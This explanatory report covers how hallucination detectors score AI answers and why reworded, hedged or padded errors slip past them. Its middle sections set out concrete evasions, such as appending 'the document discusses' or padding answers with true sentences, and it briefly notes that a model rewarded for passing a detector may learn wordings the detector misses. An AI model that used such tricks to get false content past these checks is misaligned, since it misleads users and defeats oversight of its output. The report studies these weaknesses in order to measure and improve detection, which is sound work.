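# Testing hallucination detectors on reworded and adversarially altered answers: why errors slip through and how to measure detection by technique

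## What hallucination detectors do and how their misses are counted

A hallucination detector is a program that scores an AI system's answer for false or unsupported content. Companies run detectors between a language model and its users because models write invented names and wrong figures as fluently as they write facts. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports how often this happens in RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents and that human annotators marked word by word. GPT-4, a 2023 model, put unsupported content in 9.3% of its answers, and weaker models did so in more than half of theirs.

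A hallucination detector can catch an error in one wording and miss the same error after someone paraphrases the sentence, hedges it, pads it with true detail or changes its style. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this weakness. Several of the terms needed for measuring how often this happens have more than one meaning in the literature.

### True of the world, or supported by the source

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a correct one. Many people now use it for any fluent statement that is factually wrong.

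In this report, a hallucination is content in an AI answer that is false or that is not supported by the source the answer should rest on. Researchers call being true factuality and being supported by the source faithfulness, and an answer can have one without the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so a summarisation researcher might call it a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that an answer can also follow its source closely and be wrong because the source is wrong.

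A source may also neither confirm nor contradict a claim, as when an article gives a company's revenue and the summary adds the number of employees. A faithfulness test counts the added number as unsupported, but a factuality test requires looking it up. If nobody can evaluate a claim, Liu and colleagues advise marking it as unknown instead of treating it as a hallucination.

Commercial products make this choice too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a "contextual grounding check" that compares answers with a source. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, its Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. An answer can therefore lose points for a statement even if it is true. Testers need to decide what the detector is supposed to detect before they label any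 examples, because otherwise some of the "misses" will be disagreements about the definition.

### What each kind of detector reads

A trained checker is a detector trained on labelled pairs of source and claim to decide whether the source supports the claim. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, write it as a function *f*(*d*, *c*) that takes a document *d* and a claim *c* and returns the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the claim is consistent with the document. Some checkers mark the individual words that lack support. A checker needs only the text, so it works on answers from any model. Lin and colleagues start from the premise that if a document supports or contradicts a claim, it does the same for any other wording with the same meaning. Every test of reworded answers relies on this premise.

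An LLM (large language model) judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether an answer is correct or, if the prompt includes a source, whether the source supports it. It needs only text, but every check requires a call to a model, often an expensive one. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six sets of detection metrics on the output of 37 language models. They found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgments, and that judging with a language model, GPT-4 in particular, gave the best results overall.

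A resampling detector samples several answers to the same question from the model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. The method assumes that the model will repeat facts it has learned, while invented details will vary. The simple version in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) collects five answers, splits each into claims and measures the share of claims that each pair of answers has in common. A better-known method, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one fact count as agreement, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. For example, if a model gives a birth year five times and entropy is calculated from the number of answers in each group, five matching years give an entropy of 0, a split of four against one gives about 0.50, and five different years give about 1.61, the maximum for five answers. Because it requires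 generating extra answers, semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once, according to Rathmayr and colleagues.

Internal-signal detectors use values that a model computes while it processes text. The simplest use the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, since a low probability can indicate a guess. Others use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attach a probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers. For each token, the probe computes *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name,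 date or citation is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

| Detector | What it reads | Access it needs to the model that wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained checker | The source and the answer | None |
| LLM judge | The answer, with or without a source | None |
| Resampling detector | Several answers to one question | The ability to ask again; some versions also use token probabilities |
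| Internal-signal detector, token probabilities | The probability of each token | An interface that returns probabilities |
| Internal-signal detector, probe | Activations | Usually the model's weights |

Rathmayr and colleagues' detector is an exception to the last row. They fit their probe to a separate "observer" model, which reads the source, the question and the finished answer without generating any text, so it also works on answers from closed models.

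Access to token probabilities varies by provider and model. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google returns only the 20 most likely tokens, that OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for its GPT-5 models and that Anthropic never offered them. However, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 returned probabilities but its smaller "mini" version did not. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Anyone planning to test a detector that needs token probabilities should first check that the exact model returns them.

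The families also differ in how directly they address the two questions. A trained checker compares an answer with a source. Resampling and token probabilities measure how uncertain the model is, which Belikova and Rykov call only an indirect proxy for factual support, and a model that repeats the same mistake five times will look reliable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that no family did best everywhere. On one small Llama model, more access to the model made little difference. Methods with access to text alone averaged 66.1, those with access to probabilities 66.5, and those with access to internal activations 65.9, on a scale where 50 is chance. Two methods that read activations scored 75.5 and 56.7 on the same model, a far larger gap than any between the three averages.

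### From a score to a flag

To turn a detector's score into a decision, someone sets a threshold, and the detector flags answers that score above it. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, for example, lists a score from 0 to 1, a threshold, and an action that is either "BLOCKED" or "NONE". Researchers usually choose the threshold using labelled development data that they keep separate from the test data.

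Testers need to check which way a detector's scores run. AWS scores how well the source supports an answer, so the product blocks answers *below* the threshold, and AWS notes that a higher threshold blocks more. The function of Lin and colleagues also rises with support. From here on, a higher score means a more likely hallucination, and a tester can convert a support score between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 1. Scores can also run the wrong way unintentionally. Cherif found that three of six methods gave correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones when the answers came from small models. The study covered only 600 answers, but the check is easy.

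Suppose a tester runs a detector at a fixed threshold on 200 hallucinated answers and 1,000 faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Faithful answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, or 170 / 200 = 85%. The miss rate is the remainder, 30 / 200 = 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful answers that the detector flags, or 50 / 1,000 = 5%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so collecting more answers of the other kind does not change it.

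Other common figures combine the rows. Overall accuracy here is (170 + 950) / 1,200, or 93%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 83% on the same answers. The share of flags that are correct is 170 / 220, or 77%, and it depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. With 20 hallucinated answers among the 1,000 faithful ones, the same detector would raise about 17 correct flags and 50 false ones, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct.

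A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every error. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, trained a detector on artificial errors and tested it on 1,161 real reviews containing 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies per review, it also flagged about 250 sound reviews. An editor with time to recheck them might accept that, but a company that blocks answers automatically probably would not.

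Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. To describe a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 suggests that the scoring scale is reversed.

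The table above limits the AUROC but does not determine it. There are 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer. In 170 × 950 = 161,500 of them, only the hallucinated answer is above the threshold, so the order is right. In 30 × 50 = 1,500 pairs, only the faithful answer is above it, so the order is wrong. The other 37,000 pairs have both answers on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show their order. The AUROC could therefore be anything from about 0.81 to 0.99.

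Which of two detectors scores higher can depend on the measure. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best probe with LettuceDetect, a trained checker, on the same 2,700 answers. The probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it did worse on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, scoring 0.763 against 0.792. AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely a detector's predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of hallucinations.

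### Error type, technique and detector family

Three things determine whether a detector misses a hallucination, and people often confuse them. The error type is what is wrong in the answer, such as a wrong number or an invented source. The technique is how someone has changed the error's wording or presentation without correcting it. The detector family is the kind of program that checks the answer.

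Liu and colleagues describe an article in which a company, TechCorp, reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion. A model's summary gets this backwards. Every row below has the same type of error, a contradiction of the source.

| Technique | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion. |
| Paraphrase | At $2.1 billion, TechCorp's third-quarter sales came in ahead of what analysts had forecast. |
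| Hedging | TechCorp's Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion appears to have exceeded analyst expectations. |
| Padding | TechCorp, led by Jane Smith and affected by supply problems in Southeast Asia, exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion. |
| Restyling | Good news from TechCorp! Q3 revenue hit $2.1 billion and beat the analysts. |

An altered version is an answer to which somebody has applied a technique, and it is useful only if the error survives. *AtomEval* (2026), which studies rewritten claims in fact-checking, allows a rewrite to change form, style or wording as long as the evidence still refutes it for the same reason. If the paraphrase had said that sales "came close to" the forecast, a detector that passed it would not have missed the original error, because the error would have been gone. Hedging is harder to judge because, as Liu and colleagues stress, "X is true"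 and "X is likely true" are different claims. "Appears to have exceeded" is still wrong when the article reports a miss, but a vaguer hedge might not be.

Existing labels do not always separate an error from its wording. RAGTruth sorts errors into evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. Belikova and Rykov observe that these labels combine how the content relates to the source with how explicit the error is. A low detection rate on "subtle" errors could come from either. The same problem arises if a tester paraphrases only wrong numbers and hedges only wrong names, because any difference in detection rates could be due to the techniques or to the difference between numbers and names.

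### Two neighbouring problems

This report is about rewording the *answer*, while a separate line of research rewords the *question*. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to paraphrase factual questions and recorded how often a correct answer turned into a wrong one. GPT-5 first answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset correctly, then got 9.9% of them wrong after a single paraphrase with the same meaning. This result measures the model answering the questions, which produced new errors. When a tester rewords an answer that already contains an error, no model has to answer anything again, and the result measures the detector.

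Despite their similar name, AI-text detectors judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is correct. Only an AI-text detector should flag a correct paragraph written by a language model, and only a hallucination detector should flag a false paragraph written by a person. A tester therefore can't infer anything about one kind of detector from the other's detection rates.

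Tests of reworded hallucinations can borrow two methods from research on detecting AI-written text: comparing matched versions of the same item and fixing the false-alarm rate. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) started with 1,800 human texts and compared four versions of each: the original, a text that a model wrote directly, a model's rewrite of the original, and a model's rewrite of its own text. They set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two best detectors caught 91% and 94% of the directly generated texts, but only 31% and 15% of the human texts that a model had rewritten. Because the versions came from the same items and the false-alarm rate was fixed, differences in topic or detector strictness cannot easily explain the drop. Labels are less open to dispute in a hallucination test, because a wrong revenue figure remains wrong in any wording, whereas people can disagree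 about who wrote a human text that a model has rewritten.

### Accidental and deliberate rewording

Much rewording is not meant to fool a detector. An editing step may shorten an answer or make it friendlier before the check runs, or a company may switch to a new model that phrases answers differently. Testers facing either case should run their test answers through the actual editing step or use answers from the actual new model. The relevant measures are the average detection rate across such changes and the false-alarm rate on faithful answers changed in the same way.

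Changing the model that generates the answers or inserts the errors seems to affect detectors fairly little. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that their probe loses about 0.02 AUROC on answers from a model absent from its training data. In *HalluPeer*, using a different model to insert the errors changed F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average in the first of three tasks, and generally by no more than 0.05 in the second. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini remained effective on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. These results cover natural differences between models, which are a weaker challenge than rewriting one error in many ways. AWS advertises that its Standard tier scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently than Classic does, which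 suggests that it regards wording as a problem worth fixing.

People who gain from getting false content past a detector may deliberately disguise it, for instance in a report that the detector will screen. Researchers on automated fact-checking have studied this for years, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) covers 38 attacks on claims, of which 16 generate whole sentences and 22 alter characters or words. Training can create a similar pressure without a human attacker. If developers reward a model for answers that a detector passes, the model may learn wordings that the detector misses.

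An average detection rate understates this risk because an attacker can try again. When Yu and colleagues reworded questions, a single paraphrase made 9.9% of GPT-5's correct answers wrong, while at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26%. For the detector in the worked example, with a 15% miss rate, five independent attempts would give a 56% chance that at least one gets through. That chance would be lower for real attempts, which are not independent because they share the same underlying error, but higher if the attacker could see the scores and keep each change that reduced them.

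## Why detectors that read the text miss reworded errors

Trained checkers and LLM judges read only text, so rewording an answer changes their input even when the error stays the same. Trained checkers are easier to analyse than LLM judges because their training data shows what they could have learned.

### How checkers come to rely on surface cues

Training adjusts a checker's weights until its scores fit the labels on pairs of sources and claims, which doesn't require the checker to compare facts. If the supported claims mostly repeat the source's words and the unsupported ones mostly don't, the checker can fit many labels by measuring word overlap. Length and stock phrases can also become shortcuts if they correlate with the labels. These shortcuts work on test examples from the same collection, so the checker scores well there, but they fail when someone rewrites an answer in a way that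 changes the cue without fixing the error.

Suppose the TechCorp article reads, "TechCorp reported third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analyst expectations of $2.3 billion." A summary that replaces "missing" with "beating" is false, yet 12 of its 13 words appear in the article. The sentence "Sales at the company fell short of what Wall Street had predicted" is true, but only one of its 12 words, "of", appears there. A checker that relied on word overlap alone would pass the false sentence and flag the true one.

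Simple overlap scores make this kind of mistake. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, GO FIGURE, which inserted errors into reference summaries. ROUGE, a standard overlap score, was sometimes higher for the summaries with more errors.

Trained checkers do more than count words, but they can pick up other cues from their training data. Developers often create false examples by having a program corrupt true ones, as they did for the checkers FactCC and MiniCheck. Gharsallah and colleagues mention BUMP, a set of 889 errors that people wrote by hand because model-written errors turned out to be systematically different. A checker trained on artificial errors may learn patterns specific to the program that made them.

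### Ramprasad and Wallace's stress tests

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested how much detectors depend on surface cues. It covered five specialised checkers (QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and one LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Better detectors have since replaced these six, but the study's methods still apply. All six return support scores, so they are more likely to miss a false summary when its score rises.

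The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. The features included the two-word sequences and names that a summary shares with its source, the similarity of their sentences, the proportion of new words in the summary, and the ratio of the two lengths. They then used the network to sort new summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labelled it correctly with reasonable confidence, hard if the network labelled it incorrectly without being especially unsure, and medium otherwise.

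All six detectors did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the others. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini dropped less, but they too struggled with the hard group. This pattern fits a reliance on surface cues, but labelling errors could also cause it. If human annotators mislabelled a summary, the network would tend to get it "wrong", and so would a perfect detector. Mislabelled summaries would therefore collect in the hard group and lower every detector's result there.

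The next experiment avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors, each paired with a human correction that changed as little as possible. They also had a GPT model make edits that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences and replacing words with synonyms. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and barely move after a harmless edit.

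Correcting errors did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's scores. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and for some detectors these edits changed scores more than real corrections did. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation, even when the meaning stayed the same. For example, one edit changed a statement that an author was mistaken about a test date to say that the author did not realise the test was on another day. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

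When the researchers padded a false summary with an irrelevant but true sentence from the source, every detector except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini gave it a disproportionately high score. In many cases, the padding raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

Averaging may partly explain why these detectors miss reworded errors. SummaC scores each sentence of a summary against the source and then takes the mean. If a false sentence gets 0.1 and a true one gets 0.9, the summary gets 0.5. Adding two more true sentences at 0.9 raises the summary's score to 0.7. A checker that reported the lowest sentence score would give 0.1 in both cases.

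Padding can raise a summary's score even if it contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. They then tested the phrase "the document discusses" and a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error and often more than replacing a small summarisation model with a much stronger one such as GPT-4.

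The researchers picked out some striking cases:

| Checker | Claim | Support score alone | With the added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the added phrase would get the PlayStation claim past the checker, but not the claim about water. The average gain of 0.1 to 0.15 would change the decision only for answers already close to the threshold. These results show what the checkers respond to but don't give a miss rate.

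GPT-4o-mini barely reacted to the phrases, but it sometimes scored factuality (whether a summary is true in the real world) when the task was to score faithfulness (whether the article supports it). Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles and versions altered to make a false claim appear true. With the original articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the altered articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, this rose to 3.1%. The effect is small, but it matters most for companies whose documents differ from public knowledge, for example because a policy has recently changed.

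### Faithful answers that look unfamiliar

Surface cues also cause false alarms, because a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its source. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated most of the harmless edits on human-written summaries of long documents, this time with a newer, larger version of MiniCheck. These are average support scores for 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights:

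| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's average from just above 0.5 to well below it. But on summaries of science fiction stories and scientific papers, the average fell by no more than 0.02. Legal text may be harder because its sentences are long and depend on fixed terms.

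The newer MiniCheck's average score stays steady under paraphrase, but increases and decreases in individual scores can cancel out in an average. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, MiniCheck was among the three least stable checkers on the science fiction summaries. Adding a source sentence also no longer had a consistent effect. MiniCheck's average score fell on legal summaries, rose on scientific ones and hardly moved on science fiction.

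The large drops under negation are weaker evidence than they seem. A separate program compared each edited summary with its original and found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, against about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the whole summary keeps its meaning. But one of their published examples changes a statement that data-driven solvers learn from observations to say that they do not, so a checker should lower its score for that edit.

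Checkers also had trouble with general statements. In the legal and science fiction summaries, they tended to give lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of the source, probably because the evidence for those sentences was scattered. In the scientific summaries, many checkers tended to give such sentences higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

Mujahid and colleagues assumed that the original summaries were faithful, so their study measures false alarms and cannot show whether detectors miss errors. Research on fake news offers a rough comparison for missed falsehoods. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, paraphrased real and fake news and tested 17 trained classifiers on the paraphrases. These classifiers receive no source, so they depend even more on wording. On COVID-19 news, all 17 did best on the original text.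 The F1 score of a classifier based on the language model BERT fell from 0.930 to between 0.877 and 0.922, depending on which model wrote the paraphrase.

Das and Dodge found no consistent drop on a second dataset, which sorts politicians' statements into six grades of truth. However, BERT's F1 there was only 0.232 before paraphrasing, so it had little room to fall. Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing changed the emotional tone of some texts, even when the paraphrase was close to the original by a standard similarity score.

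### LLM judges handle plain paraphrase better

An LLM judge doesn't need such labelled pairs, so it is less likely to treat word overlap as a sign of support. But it can still score a quality other than the one the prompt asks for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, the social-science term for whether a measure of one quality also picks up others. The paper cites evidence that LLM judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

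Recent judges seem to cope well with generic rewording. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) tested 11 models as judges of faithfulness, using two sets of automatically generated tests. An existing tool generated the first set from a fixed list of edits, including paraphrases and changes of format and length. For the second set, an AI agent designed tests for the specific judging task. Ludwick and Hsiao also measured how well each judge separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labeled benchmark.

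On the fixed tests, strong and weak judges got similarly high pass rates. The judges' ranking by pass rate barely matched their ranking on FaithBench (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the tailored tests gave a correlation of 0.85. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 11 judges and 55 fixed test cases, but stability alone is a poor measure of a judge's quality. A judge that approved every answer would pass every test that requires its verdict to stay the same.

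Judges also need to detect when an answer gets worse. Gharsallah and colleagues report that in the 2024 benchmark FBI, which altered answers in 22 ways, LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. In their own study, they paraphrased correct answers and then added progressively more errors over four steps. One version moved the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and a later one also changed the year. Methods that split an answer into separate claims and checked each one tracked the decline better than judges that rated the whole answer. This may be because splitting removes much of the surrounding wording before the check.

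### Hedged and confident answers

The clearest evidence on tone comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), in which researchers at Seoul National University and elsewhere built a benchmark called EMBER. They took answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect and used GPT-4o to add either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", or an expression of confidence. Human annotators then checked the results. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer to assess. The following rates are for 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers from GPT-4:

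| Judge | False-alarm rate: plain | Hedged | Confident | Detection rate: plain | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 9.9% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 67.9% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.4% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.5% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 8.8% | 82.1% | 88.6% | 83.3% |

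Four of the five judges caught more errors when the answers were hedged, because they became more likely to reject any hedged answer. This also led to more false alarms. GPT-4o rejected about 160 more correct answers and only about 10 more incorrect ones. On answers from a different model, its false-alarm rate rose less, from 11.1% to 17.7%. The fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, caught fewer errors when they were hedged, but the difference was about five answers.

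Confident wording raised detection rates or left them about the same for all five judges. In a smaller test on 100 answers, tone had almost no effect on human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain and confident versions and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

Tone also mattered in a second task, where the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. When only the correct response contained a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. These judges are now old, and larger models were generally less affected, so we can't assume the figures apply to current models.

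Hedging is a weak sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, so a detector that flagged every hedged answer would miss about three quarters of the errors. It would also flag 11.1% of the right answers. Ranking answers by the strength of their wording gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

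Getting models to hedge when they are unsure may not help raters much in recognising wrong answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested this by rewording a model's least confident justifications to sound uncertain. Rewording all the justifications worked at least as well, because the model's confidence did not reliably identify its mistakes.

### Labels, records and citations

Information supplied alongside an answer can also influence a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges two summaries, one from a language model and one from a traditional summarisation program. They changed only the labels, which were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced by an official-looking badge with no useful information. The labels changed the judges' rankings and the reasons they gave.

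Tapwal and colleagues also found that cues of length and confidence changed the outcome for identical summaries. This seems to conflict with EMBER, where confident wording had little effect on the larger judges, but the tasks differ. Choosing the better of two summaries leaves more room for style to affect the judgment than comparing an answer with a reference does.

An official record can have a much larger effect. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied answers that cited an outdated document, using internet technical standards called RFCs. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and its replacement. In some runs they also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force. The researchers deliberately removed some replacements from this record, so that it wrongly listed the old document as current.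 They counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. The results for the 24 errors that the record failed to show were:

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The answers were identical in both columns, so the record must have caused the difference. The drop also appeared when the researchers removed a different random set of replacements, and when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Either change also brought back false alarms on documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

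The study covers one kind of error in one collection, and trusting an official record is often sensible. Judges also don't follow every cue. Shah and colleagues cite research in which judges moved towards earlier scores they had been told to ignore, but also research in which judges often disregarded a wrong reference answer.

Citing a source can also make an answer seem more authoritative. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations and recorded how often seven models responded with false content. Compared with no citation, adding an invented citation to a false claim lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points. It raised the error rate of two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 4.6 points and made no significant difference for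 DeepSeek V3.2.

Invented citations caused more errors when the claim was *true*, raising the error rate for all seven models, by between 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. If the same models were used as judges, they could produce more false alarms. Neither the journal's prestige nor the region suggested by the author's surname made a consistent difference.

Khurana and colleagues tested models that were responding to claims, and a judge that can check a source document might behave differently. Adding an invented citation also puts a second error into the answer, so when a judge flags it, a tester needs to know whether the claim or the citation caused the flag.

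### Are such tests fair?

Ramprasad and Wallace anticipate the objection that their altered summaries fall outside the checkers' training distribution. The training data probably included no summaries ending with "The document discusses", so a strange score on one might reveal little about a checker's normal performance. They reply that developers offer these checkers for use on arbitrary documents and summaries, so it is unclear what "outside the distribution" would mean.

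The reply is convincing for paraphrases, hedges and true but irrelevant details, because people and models write these all the time, but less convincing for the stock phrase on its own, which no one would submit as an answer. MiniCheck's support score of 0.98 for that phrase reveals a shortcut but doesn't predict how often the checker will miss errors in practice. Developers who expect deliberate evasion have less reason to dismiss odd inputs, since an attacker can choose any text that gets past the checker.

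More seriously, some edits don't do what the tester intended. Rewrites that lose the original error make attacks look more successful than they are, as *AtomEval* warns, and supposedly harmless edits can introduce new errors, as in the negated summaries above. Ludwick and Hsiao used a panel of GPT-5.2 judgments to check whether each generated test suited its purpose, made the intended change and had the right expected result. About 39% of the possible cases from the fixed list and 43% of those from their own system failed at least one check.

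## Whether internal signals and repeated sampling survive rewording

Internal-signal and resampling detectors have possible but limited advantages over detectors that read only the text. A probe uses the model's activations, which may represent a sentence's meaning as well as its wording. A resampling detector uses the model's other answers to the same question, which nobody has reworded.

### What a probe learns

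To train a probe, researchers start with statements or answers labelled true or false. They run the language model on each one and record its activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. They then adjust the probe's weights until its outputs fit the labels. They usually try several layers and keep the one that works best.

A probe could plausibly track whether an answer is true, however it is worded. A model learns from text that states the same fact in many ways, so it may represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" similarly. But if the true and false examples used to train the probe also differ in another way, such as how common their phrasing is, the probe may learn that difference, much as trained checkers learn word overlap.

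A linear probe with weights **w** computes the score σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), so if rewording changes the activations from **h** to **h** + **d**, the value inside σ changes by **w**·**d**. Suppose that value is 2 for a hallucinated answer, which gives a score of 0.88. If a paraphrase lowers it by 3, the score falls to 0.27, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the error. A paraphrase that changes the activations only in directions orthogonal to **w** doesn't change the score.

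The same formula shows why AUROC can stay the same when detection gets worse. If a technique lowers the value by 3 for every answer, true or false, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But at a fixed threshold, the detector flags fewer hallucinations.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models on four datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to sound like the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They used a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to each reply when prompted to say whether a statement is correct. On plain true-or-false statements, all three reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell as the text became less predictable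 to the model.

Haller and colleagues measured predictability with perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a typo cuts one of those probabilities to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 5.3. Haller and colleagues use high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the model's training data. They confirmed, for one model with public training data, that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer word sequences.

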